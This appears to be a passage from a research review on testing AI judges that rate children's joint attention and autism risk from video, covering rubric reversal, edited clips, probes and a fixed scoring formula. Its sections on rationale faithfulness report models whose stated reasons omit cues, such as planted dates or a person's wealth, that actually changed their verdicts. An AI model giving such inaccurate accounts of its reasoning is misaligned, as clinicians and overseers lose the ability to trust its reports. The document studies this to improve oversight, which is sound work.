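| Same score when repeated | 98% | 86% |
| Same score after reversal | 81% | 82% |
| Agreement lost to reversal | 17 points | 4 points |

Reversal must account for most of Gemma's disagreement, because its judgements almost never change otherwise, while most of GPT-5.4's disagreement is ordinary variation. The models therefore differ in how robust they are to reversal, although they look equally robust in the second row. Across seven models and five collections of text, reversal lowered agreement by more than two points in 30 of 35 cases.

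Kim and colleagues ran the reversed rubric twice as well, to check whether reversing the scale simply made GPT-4o mini's answers erratic. The model was fairly consistent in each direction. The two reversed runs agreed 87% of the time and the two normal runs 90%, but a normal run and a reversed one agreed only 65% of the time.

The type of criterion seemed to matter. For most models, checking a summary's facts against its source was among the least affected criteria. In another collection, theory of mind (judging what other people know or intend) was among the three most affected abilities for six of the seven models. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that models are steadier when they can check something against a text, though some of their other categories don't fit this. If the hypothesis is right, judgements of joint attention are likely to be fragile.

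Averaging a normal and a reversed score usually improved agreement with human ratings compared with a single run. But in 20 further comparisons, it never clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, so much of the benefit may come simply from averaging two runs.

This control would need adjusting for Shi and Choo's three labels. If they are numbered from 1 to 3, Moderate is 2 in both directions, so a judge that rated every clip Moderate, the most common label in their answer key, would pass perfectly. The test would have to concentrate on clips near the ends of the scale or use a rubric with four levels.

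### Matched clips for joint attention

None of these controls shows whether a child's glance changes the rating. Testing this requires pairs of clips in which the child's gaze differs but everything else, including the head, hands, voice and parent, stays the same. The child looks from the toy to the parent's face and back in one clip, and keeps looking at the toy in the other.

Two-year-olds won't keep their heads still on request as an adult can, so researchers need another way to get matching clips. They could search long recordings for moments that nearly match, although something else will always differ, or use software to redraw the eyes in a real clip. Editing gives much better control, but the eyes may look strange. It is probably best to edit most of the clips and use a smaller set of real near-matches to check that the results go in the same direction.

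Changing one person's behaviour while keeping everything else the same is hard, because people respond to each other. If the parent smiles when the child looks up, removing the glance leaves the parent smiling for no apparent reason. The edited clip shows something that would rarely happen, and the model might give it a lower rating because it is odd, not because the glance is missing. It is safer to use clips in which the parent doesn't respond before the clip ends. Researchers who want to study the whole exchange can remove the glance and the smile together, but then they can't tell which of the two affected the rating.

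A quick glance can also fall between the sampled frames and never reach the model, so researchers should check which frames the model receives. A failure caused by sampling is still a failure of the system, but changing the rubric won't fix it.

Each clip needs a third version with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a different wall colour or shirt. This shows how much the rating changes after any edit at all. It might also expose a hidden heuristic, for example if children get lower ratings in shabbier rooms. (Irrelevant labels, such as a diagnosis in the prompt, come up in the next section.)

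People should check the clips before they are given to any model. Viewers who don't know the study's purpose can try to pick out the edited clips from a mixture of edited and untouched ones, and should do no better than chance. Other viewers can note where the child is looking and how the child seems to feel, in case editing the eyes also makes the child look sad. The editing software may leave traces that people miss but a model detects, so the "unchanged" version should go through the same software with the gaze left as it was.

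Experts then rate the same versions, and their ratings become the target for the model. They see the two versions in each pair several weeks apart so that they don't recognise the pair. If removing the glance doesn't change an expert's rating, a model that ignores the glance agrees with that expert, regardless of the rubric. Experts may weigh gaze differently, as Shi and Choo's pathologists did, so the model should be compared with each expert separately.

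Finally, every judge rates some clips twice without any edit, as Kim and colleagues did with their rubric. These repeats supply the noise baseline. (A later section gives measured rates of instability.)

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an expert and two models rate 100 sets of clips as Poor, Moderate or Strong. The researchers chose clips near the boundary between two labels, because removing one glance from a very lively exchange might not change the label. The table counts how many ratings fell and how many rose in each comparison:

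| Comparison | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip rated again | 5 fell, 5 rose | 6 fell, 6 rose | 7 fell, 7 rose |
| Walls and clothes recoloured | 6 fell, 5 rose | 7 fell, 6 rose | 15 fell, 15 rose |
| Glance at the parent removed | 43 fell, 5 rose | 8 fell, 7 rose | 31 fell, 14 rose |

Removing the glance changed 48 of the expert's ratings and 45 of Model B's. Changing the colour of the walls and clothes also changed 30 of Model B's ratings, so many of the 45 changes may have nothing to do with gaze, and Model B may not use gaze as the expert does.

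Random changes go up about as often as down, so subtracting the rises from the falls largely cancels them. This leaves a net fall of 38 for the expert, 17 for Model B and 1 for Model A. With $b$ falls and $c$ rises among $n$ clips, the standard error of the net fall, as a share of the clips, is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For Model B, the standard error is about 0.065, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 30 clips per 100. The interval for the expert runs from 27 to 49, and for Model A from −7 to 9. Model B responds to the glance, though probably less than the expert does. If several clips came from each family, the intervals would be wider.

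The net figure would not show that changes to walls and clothes affect Model B's ratings, because the falls and rises cancel exactly. No colour consistently raises or lowers the ratings, but an individual child's rating can still depend on the wallpaper. That matters to the child's family even if the effect averages out over 100 children.

Model A's result has several possible explanations, so the researchers can ask it directly whether the child looked at the parent. If the answer is yes for 90 of the original clips and 10 of the edited ones, the model can detect the glance but doesn't use it. If the answer is yes for 60 of the originals and 58 of the edited clips, the model can't tell the versions apart, perhaps because it relies on the head, which stayed still in both.

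To find out, the researchers make four versions of each clip, crossing the direction of the eyes with that of the head. The parent has to sit close enough to the toy for a sideways glance to be possible. Suppose Model A rates this share of each version Strong:

| | Eyes go to the parent | Eyes stay on the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Head turns to the parent | 70% | 66% |
| Head stays on the toy | 31% | 30% |

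Model A relies mostly on head direction. Turning the head raises the share by 39 points in the top row and 36 in the bottom row, or 37.5 on average. Moving the eyes raises it by 4 and 1, or 2.5 on average.

The same four versions also show how a judge combines two cues. If the judge requires both the eyes and the head to turn, only the top left cell will be high. If it accepts either, only the bottom right cell will be low. The earlier regression example gave judges like these identical weights, but only ten clips in 100 contained exactly one cue there, compared with half the clips here.

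## What written reasons and internal activity reveal

Matched clips can show whether a glance changes a rating, but a clinician who gets a rating from an AI judge can usually consult only the written rationale. Researchers can test how reliable that rationale is by changing a cue and checking whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can look for the cue there too.

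### Labels that change verdicts but not reasons

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this kind of test on six language models that are now old. Each model chose the better of two texts and briefly explained why, for 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added an invented label to each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. Other labels gave the text's source or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

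They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels change places. But their tables contain a net figure, which is how often the model picked the first text under one label minus how often it picked that text under the other. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel out, as in the previous section's example. An earlier version of the study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the rates behind one of these figures. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points.

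The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label. The table gives both rates for the date labels and five of the models:

| Model | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned the date | Stories: shift | Mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
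| Gemma-3-27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates.

A net shift of 30 points over 100 pairs means that in at least 30 pairs GPT-4o chose whichever answer had the newer date. If its rationales were complete, at least 30% of them would have mentioned the date, but none did. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of all its rationales, but these may not be the ones for pairs where the date decided the verdict. It also mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, although its choices shifted by only 3 points, which shows that a model can mention a label that didn't affect its verdict.

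The prompt probably explains some of these omissions. It told the models to consider correctness and clarity, state their choice, and then explain why the chosen text was better. A model that followed these instructions would cite correctness and clarity whatever had influenced its choice. A date also has some relevance to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. But a rubric for joint attention that asks for reasons in terms of gaze, action and vocalisation creates the same problem as this prompt, because the rationale will mention those criteria whatever influenced the judgement.

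These models were judging texts, not people. For a child, the equivalent label might be a line in the prompt saying that a doctor has referred the child for an autism assessment. Researchers could compare the ratings and reasons a model gives for a description of a clip with and without that line. If the rubric says to score only what happens in the clip, the line should have no effect. There is some reason to worry that it would, because rating a child's engagement seems closer to judging a story than to checking a fact. Averaged over all the labels, verdicts shifted more on the stories than on the factual answers (23 points against 18), and the reasons mentioned the labels less (2% against 10%).

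The problem predates this use of models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers and found that their step-by-step reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the nudge. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Marioriyad and colleagues, these models often followed a hint hidden in the question but rarely acknowledged it.

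### Comparing the reasons with what changes the answer

Planted labels test only the influences that the researcher thought of. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader method, which tests the influence of all the information a question gives about the people in it. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the other applicant, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

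The method has five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages, skills and genders.
2. It rewrites the question once for each concept, removing or changing that concept and keeping the rest.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The researchers calculate each concept's causal effect, which is how far the answers move when the concept changes, and how often the explanations present it as a reason.
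5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts.

The causal effect uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ is its probability after the change. If the answers stay the same, $D$ is 0. In the nursing example, the first applicant's share rose from 26% to 70% and the second's fell from 74% to 30%, so $D$ is about 0.42. (To get steadier estimates, Matton and colleagues also pooled information across questions.)

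Their social bias task is closer to judging behaviour, because each question briefly describes two people and asks for a judgement about them. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The models had to say which man is generally incompetent, or that it is impossible to tell.

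| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected its answers a lot. Its faithfulness score is −0.34. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 (90% interval 0.17 to 1.00), which suggests fairly faithful explanations, yet they almost never mentioned wealth, which affected its answers almost as much as behaviour did. With only three concepts, one good match can produce a high score despite a serious omission, so the individual rows are more informative than the score.

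GPT-4o nearly always answered that it was impossible to tell because the behaviour was ambiguous. When the information about wealth was removed, it often picked the man who asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity. The caution may be welcome, but the explanation gives the wrong reason for it. Similarly, a model rating a clip of a child might choose Moderate, or decline to rate it, because the description mentions the family's income or ethnicity, and then give unclear gaze as the reason.

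Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the intervals are too wide to rank them. Explanations from the two GPT models showed a clearer pattern across concepts. They consistently cited what people did and left out who they were, regardless of which had affected the answer. A rationale that lists a child's looks and gestures is therefore weak evidence that they decided the rating, because these models would have written much the same thing anyway.

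The models scored lower on 30 medical questions, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned this. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had far less effect.

Shi and Choo's descriptions of parents and children would suit this method because they already separate gaze, action and vocalisation. Correlated concepts would be a problem, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge for their own data. When a child looks up at the parent and shows them a toy, researchers may need to delete both cues together, as with picture and sound in the previous section.

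### Reasons about pictures

An AI model judging filmed behaviour can be influenced by things nobody wrote into the prompt, such as how large the child appears on screen. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) compared visual and written influences in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using 100 questions about which of two outlined objects was closer to the camera. They put some nudges in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others in the image, such as a thicker outline around one object.

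They examined the reasoning only where the nudge had determined the model's answer, meaning that the model was right when the nudge favoured the correct object and wrong when it favoured the other. GPT-4.1 then sorted the reasoning by whether it relied on the nudge, mentioned but dismissed it, or never mentioned it. This avoids the ambiguity in Qwen3's 57%, because the nudge affected the answer in every case they counted.

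Most of the models almost never mentioned relying on a nudge. Those that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, mentioned it much more often, but less often for nudges in the image than in the text. This group included o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models. The comparison between groups is a bit uncertain because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to get Gemini to copy its reasoning into its answer.

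Balasubramanian and colleagues also noticed cases where a model's reasoning supported one answer but the model gave the other. One model noted that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Anyone reading rationales can look for this mismatch without running an experiment. If a model writes that a child never looked up or responded but gives a rating of Strong, something outside the stated reasons probably produced the rating.

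Two studies from September 2026 edited the photographs themselves. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which software removes one object, such as a backpack, from a photo. The researchers measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit. If a rating went from 70% Strong, 20% Moderate and 10% Poor to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift would be 0.3. The researchers then correlated the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the object. A model whose reasons track its evidence should mention the objects whose removal moves its answers most.

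The test covered eight open VLMs and about 5,300 pairs of photos from two collections. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the correlations averaged 0.30 on one collection and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first, the averages were 0.20 and 0.13, and all eight models had lower correlations on both collections. This is surprising because reasoning that comes before an answer can influence it.

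Noise may explain some of the gap. When the software redrew each photo without removing anything, as a control, Qwen3.5-9B's top answer still changed for 8% of photos if it reasoned first, compared with 14% when an object was removed. When it answered first, the figures were about 4% and 9%. A model that reasons first writes new reasoning for each version of the photo, and any difference in wording can change the answer. Those random changes would lower the correlation even if the stated reasons were equally accurate. Either way, the correlations are low, and counting mentions is a generous test, because an explanation can mention a backpack without treating it as a reason.

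Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, started instead with a feature that the model had cited, changed it in the picture and asked the question again. One model had cited the strings when it identified a racket. After software replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

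They tested six VLMs on 300 pictures with questions. After the first edit, between 46% and 62% of the new explanations fitted the altered picture, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 61%. Gemini was the only closed model in either study, and much stronger ones exist now. The scores also depend on which model does the grading. When GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B for extracting the cited features and grading the responses, Gemini's overall score fell from about 0.60 to 0.54.

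A model can fail this test even if its first explanation was true, because it may have used the strings the first time and then not noticed that they were gone. In the previous section's example, asking directly whether the child looked up would show whether the model had noticed that the glance was gone.

### What a probe shows

Researchers can also look for a cue inside the model. A language model divides its input into small pieces and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every piece, and these numbers are its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something about the input from that state:

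$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the predicted probability of, for example, the child in the clip looking at the parent. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on clips with known answers, then tests the probe on new ones. If it predicts accurately, the state contains information about the child's gaze.

Even if a probe can detect gaze in the model's internal state, the model may not use that information in its ratings. The state may also contain the colour of the playroom wall, and a probe trained on wall colours would find it even if no rating depended on it. The probe learns its weights from the researcher's labels, while the model's later layers apply weights learned in training, which may give gaze no weight or the wrong sign.

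Probes can also succeed by detecting an easier feature that occurs alongside the intended one. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) raises this problem for research on emotion, where the test sentences often contain emotion words, so a probe may be detecting vocabulary. Its own tests include clinical vignettes that convey emotion only through the situation. Similarly, a probe for gaze could be detecting head direction, unless the clips include people whose head and eyes point in different directions.

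To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the state. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the state to push it towards, for example, "looking at the parent". In activation patching, they copy part of the state from one run into another, such as from the clip with the glance into the clip without it. If the rating changes, that part of the state can influence it. Large enough changes may disrupt any model, so researchers compare steering with random changes of the same size.

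### Encoding and readout

The lens model of human judgement separates the cues available in a situation from how a judge uses them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) splits that use into encoding, in which an AI model builds the cues into its internal state, and readout, in which it turns that state into an answer. Psychologists can only infer these steps from a human judge's verdicts and reports, but researchers can measure an AI model's internal states.

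Laubrock asked six small open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He took a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the words "AI" and "human", with no room for reasoning, then measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of text:

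$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(A)$$

Each pair has one AI text and one human text. $A$ is the share of pairs in which the AI text gets the higher AI score, and $z$ converts that share to a position on the normal curve. The scores put 50% of pairs in the right order when $d'$ is 0, which is chance, 76% when it is 1, and 24% when it is −1.

| Texts | Probes (median) | Gemma 3 12B's answers, before and after post-training | Qwen3-8B's answers, before and after |
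|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.36, −0.81 | −0.68, −0.80 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.02, 0.07 | −0.36, −1.01 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 1.64, 0.68 | 0.55, −0.02 |

The probes distinguished the texts, but the models' answers mostly did not, and several models ranked the texts in the wrong order, which gives a negative $d'$. Leniency, a tendency to avoid answering "AI", can't explain this because it lowers every score and leaves the order unchanged. On average, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

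A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, which makes their success less impressive. Still, their success shows that the texts contained usable evidence, so a lack of evidence can't explain the bad answers. Laubrock also estimated which features of the chat messages the answers followed, much as researchers estimate how a human judge weighs cues. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although in these messages those features indicated the opposite.

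To find where post-training had lowered $d'$, Laubrock copied internal states between versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 before post-training and −0.04 after the first stage. Laubrock copied states from the earlier version into the later one, halfway through the network. Copying only the states for the text left $d'$ low, at −0.11, but copying the states for the question and answer cue that follow the text raised it to 0.41. At that depth, the versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers the states for the text also mattered, at least in Apertus, so encoding and readout can't be cleanly separated.

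Post-training can also repair a readout. Probes could tell true negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Apertus's answers had a $d'$ of −0.88 before post-training and 4.54 afterwards, the highest value the test allowed.

Laubrock then trained one model, OLMo 2, on ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. Adding the judgements raised $d'$ on the newspaper segments from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chats. Training a model on expert labels for joint attention could go wrong in the same way if all the videos come from one kind of setting, even though the model still encodes the right cue.

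These models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and they gave one-word answers about texts. In a pilot, larger commercial models also failed to label AI messages as AI, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings put the messages in roughly the right order, so its errors came mostly from a badly placed threshold. A model's wrong verdicts may therefore come from bad encoding, a bad readout or a badly placed threshold, and an agreement score can't be used to determine which.

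### Why attention maps are weak evidence

Some researchers explain a VLM's answer with an attention map, a picture meant to show which parts of the image the model drew on most. Ding and colleagues warn that such maps can misrepresent the model, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* lists attention among the explanations that often look plausible without being faithful. A bright patch over a child's eyes therefore may not mean that the model used the child's gaze.

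An attention weight measures how strongly one position in the model draws on another. It doesn't show what information moves between them or what later layers do with it. A model could attend to the eyes because they help it find a face, then judge the gaze from the angle of the head. Most models also have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights, and the results can differ considerably depending on how a researcher averages or selects among them.

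Information also moves between positions inside the model. In Laubrock's experiment, replacing the states for the text halfway through the network made little difference, because later positions already held the relevant information. An attention map from those layers could therefore highlight words that no longer had much effect on the answer. Changing the eyes in the image and asking again is a much better test of whether they affect the model's judgement.

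### Emotion and gaze

Studies of how language models process social cues internally have concentrated on emotion. *Whether, Not Which* cites earlier work by Zhang and Zhong in which models separated emotions more sharply in their internal states than in their answers, a result similar to Laubrock's.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the layer where a probe best detects emotion can be the wrong place to look for the states that affect a model's output. The paper covers three models that take text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on speech or images recognised emotion in text best at layer 27 of 28. But steering that layer towards joy raised the joy in the model's writing by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a random change. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

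Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares one layer with four. Steering layer 18 alone raised joy by 0.15, with an interval that just includes zero. Still, the layer where a probe detects a cue best may have almost no influence on what the model does. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also places the most responsive layers in the middle of the network. However, both studies changed the emotion a model expressed, so their findings may not apply to how a model judges someone else's face.

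*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) has a design closer to what a study of joint attention would need. It finds units that respond to a particular emotion while a model recognises emotions in faces or voices, then switches them off or strengthens them to test how this affects recognition.

Research on gaze seems to have mostly examined models' answers. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) tests whether models can tell that two people are looking at each other or at the same thing. It suggests that shared attention is harder because the model must work out where two lines of sight meet. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that models rely on head direction rather than eye direction also comes from answers, so it can't show whether the models fail to encode eye direction or encode it but don't use it.

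The clips that cross head and eye direction, described in the previous section, could settle this for an open model. A researcher would train a probe to predict eye direction from the model's internal states, using clips in which head direction doesn't reveal eye direction. If the probe fails at every layer, the model probably never encoded eye direction in a usable form, and the first fixes to try would be better images or training on gaze. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can copy internal states from the clip with the glance into the model's run on the clip without it, first for the part of the image that shows the eyes and then for the question that follows. If copying the states for the question changes the model's answer about where the child looked but not its joint attention rating, the model encodes the glance and can report it, and the fault lies in how it uses the glance when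 rating the child.

Outsiders can run these internal tests only on open models. For a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, a clinic would have to rely on altered clips and the written reasons, unless the developer ran the tests itself.

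## Fixing the scoring rule outside the model

The tests described so far are attempts to infer how a model weighs cues. Another option is to have the model only record what it observes, and use a published formula to turn that record into a verdict. Readers can then look up the weights in the formula instead of estimating them.

In October 2026, Li, Ruan and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*. It screens preschool children for autism using three to six minutes of free play filmed at home by a parent. They intend it for children who are waiting to see a specialist after a parent questionnaire raised concerns. Like Shi and Choo's study of speech-language pathologists, it separates observation from judgement, but it uses arithmetic to produce the final judgement.

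### From video to event table

Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a table of events from the video. Each row gives a start and end time, a short description, the matching feature from a list of 11, a note on the context, and a confidence of "certain" or "possible". Six features concern social communication, such as avoidant eye contact, and five concern restricted or repetitive behaviour, such as hand-flapping. The reasons for a row may cite only what is visible between its start and end times. The model is not given the child's age at this stage, so that information can't affect the table.

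An observer can write that a child "didn't respond" when there was nothing to respond to, so the model may record a lack of joint attention or social response only after an adult has made a bid for the child's attention, such as calling the child's name or holding out a toy. The model must name the bid in the row. It records typical behaviour, such as pointing to share something or taking turns, in separate rows as counter-evidence.

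A second model call then adjusts the table for age without seeing the video. For example, playing alone is typical until about three and a half. The model may lower a row's confidence from certain to possible and explain why, but it may not delete a row, raise a confidence or relabel a behaviour as typical. It can also add a row for a general lack of interest in other people, but only if the table records no social overtures.

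### From table to score

Each feature has a weight based on how much more common it is among autistic children:

$$w_f = \ln\frac{\text{sensitivity}_f}{1-\text{specificity}_f}$$

Sensitivity is the share of autistic children who show feature $f$, and 1 minus specificity is the share of typically developing children who show it. For stereotyped movements, such as hand-flapping or rocking, Li and colleagues assume these shares are 88% and 14%. Their ratio is 6.3, and its logarithm is 1.838. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the formula can sum the evidence.

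Each feature counts once, however many rows mention it. It gets its full weight if any row is certain, and a quarter of that weight if all are only possible. The social features tend to occur together, so the system caps their total at 1.5. The repetitive features have no cap. An overall score below 1.5 means low risk, 1.5 up to 1.8 intermediate, and 1.8 or more high. The system flags children at intermediate or high risk.

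Suppose a child's social features add up to 1.2 and the table also has one "possible" stereotyped movement:

$$1.2 + 0.25 \times 1.838 = 1.66$$

The child is at intermediate risk, so the system flags them. Without the movement, the total would be 1.2 and the risk low. If the row were marked "certain", the total would be 3.04 and the risk high.

The weights look more precise than the evidence behind them. Only one of the 11 pairs of sensitivity and specificity comes directly from a diagnostic study, which compared autistic children with children who had a language disorder. The researchers estimated the rest from published findings. For stereotyped movements, they cite evidence that 96–100% of autistic children and 25–63% of typically developing ones show at least one restricted or repetitive behaviour in a short observation. Those figures would give a weight of at most 1.4, which is too low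 for one clear instance to flag a child. Stereotyped movements alone may well be rarer among typically developing children, but the weight of 1.838 is still a guess.

Under this formula, counter-evidence also can't lower the total, although it can prevent the row for a general lack of social interest. For six of the 11 features, including failure to respond to a bid for joint attention, a single "certain" row is enough to flag a child. A child who clearly ignored one such bid would reach 1.5 even if the table recorded ten other bids that the child answered.

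Bayes' rule would also include features that the child didn't show. The researchers leave these out because a short clip may offer no chance to see a behaviour. With their figures, every omitted term is negative, so including them would lower the total. The total is therefore closer to an upper bound on the evidence for autism, though the researchers call it a lower bound.

### Results on 43 children

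The researchers tested the system three times on clips of 43 children, 12 of them autistic. They also tested simpler versions, including one in which the model gave a verdict directly from the video. The last row of the table shows what a judge would score by always answering "typical":

| Source of the label | Accuracy | Autistic children flagged (recall) | Typical children cleared (specificity) | Clips whose label changed between runs |
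|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict from the video | 69.0% | 86.1% | 62.4% | 16.3% |
| Event table, model's verdict | 77.5% | 41.7% | 91.4% | 20.9% |
| Event table with the rules on bids and evidence, model's verdict | 81.4% | 47.2% | 94.6% | 16.3% |
| The same tables, formula | 86.0% | 63.9% | 94.6% | 18.6% |
| Always "typical" | 72.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The direct verdict finds most of the autistic children but is less accurate overall than always answering "typical". The full system labels 37 of the 43 children correctly in each run, six more than always answering "typical" would. The formula accounts for about two of those six. Over three runs, the formula flagged autistic children 23 times out of 36, compared with 17 for the model's own verdict on the same tables, and specificity didn't change.

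That gain is encouraging but fragile. Li and colleagues set the cap and cut-offs after an earlier run on the same children. When they reset these values with each child left out in turn, accuracy fell to between 83% and 85%, closer to the 81.4% accuracy of the model's verdict. With only 12 autistic children in the sample, misclassifying one more lowers recall by about eight percentage points.

Age is another problem. The autistic children were about four months older on average, and a ranking by age alone has an AUC of 0.706. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic child ranks above a randomly chosen typical one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The system's AUC is 0.851, but the 95% interval for one run is 0.72 to 1.00, so it might be barely better than age. The age adjustment could also have helped because it mostly lowers the scores of younger children, who were more often typical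 in this sample but won't be elsewhere. A test with groups of the same age would show how much the observations contribute.

About eight in ten of the children flagged in a typical run were autistic. In a population where 3% of children are autistic, the same error rates would mean that about a quarter of flagged children were autistic. In either setting, a low score can't rule out autism, because the system misses more than a third of autistic children.

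### Labels that change between runs

All these runs used temperature 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next piece of text and so give the same answer each time. Yet in eight versions of the system, between 16% and 37% of clips changed label across three runs. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro received an identical request five times, and its accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 76.7%. The researchers trace the problem to the provider's servers, where the way requests are batched can affect the calculations, and customers can't fix it.

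The formula didn't make the labels steadier. Eight clips changed label between runs when the formula scored the tables, and seven did when the model judged the same tables. The formula always gives the same table the same score, but each run produces a new table, and one extra row can push the total over a cut-off. Six of the 12 autistic children exceeded the cut-off in every run, three in some runs and three in none. The three who never exceeded it had nearly empty tables, so no choice of weights would have identified them.

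The researchers prefer to count the clips that a system labels correctly in every run. This count rose from 26 with the direct verdict to 32 with the full system. A system that always answered "typical" would score 31.

In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues (2025) found much steadier results when Gemini models rated behaviours in 50 YouTube videos of children. Ratings from repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.92. But the videos were chosen for clear views of the child's face and hands, and a rating from 0 to 3 doesn't flip as easily as a yes-or-no label near a cut-off. Steady ratings can also be wrong, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one autistic five-year-old a 0, meaning typical, on every behaviour in all five runs. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated essay scores made them more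 stable but not more accurate.

### What the formula guarantees

With a fixed formula, a clinician can trace a flag to particular rows, watch those seconds of video, delete any rows that are wrong and recalculate the score. A clinic can also move the cut-off without running the model again. If it flagged only high-risk children, recall on these clips would be 61% and specificity 98%. The child's clothes or the state of the living room can affect the verdict only by changing a row, so a hidden heuristic could still influence the observations but not how they are weighted.

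If a model judges gaze from the head instead of the eyes, for instance, it may record avoidant eye contact that never happened, which can add as much as 1.447 to the score. A model may also infer a behaviour from its surroundings. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often confidently reported an object that researchers had removed from the picture. Similarly, a model might record repetitive play because a child is sitting alone with a toy car. Timestamps make this easy to test. Researchers could replace the seconds a row cites with other footage of the same child and run the model again. If the row still appears, the model didn't base it on those seconds.

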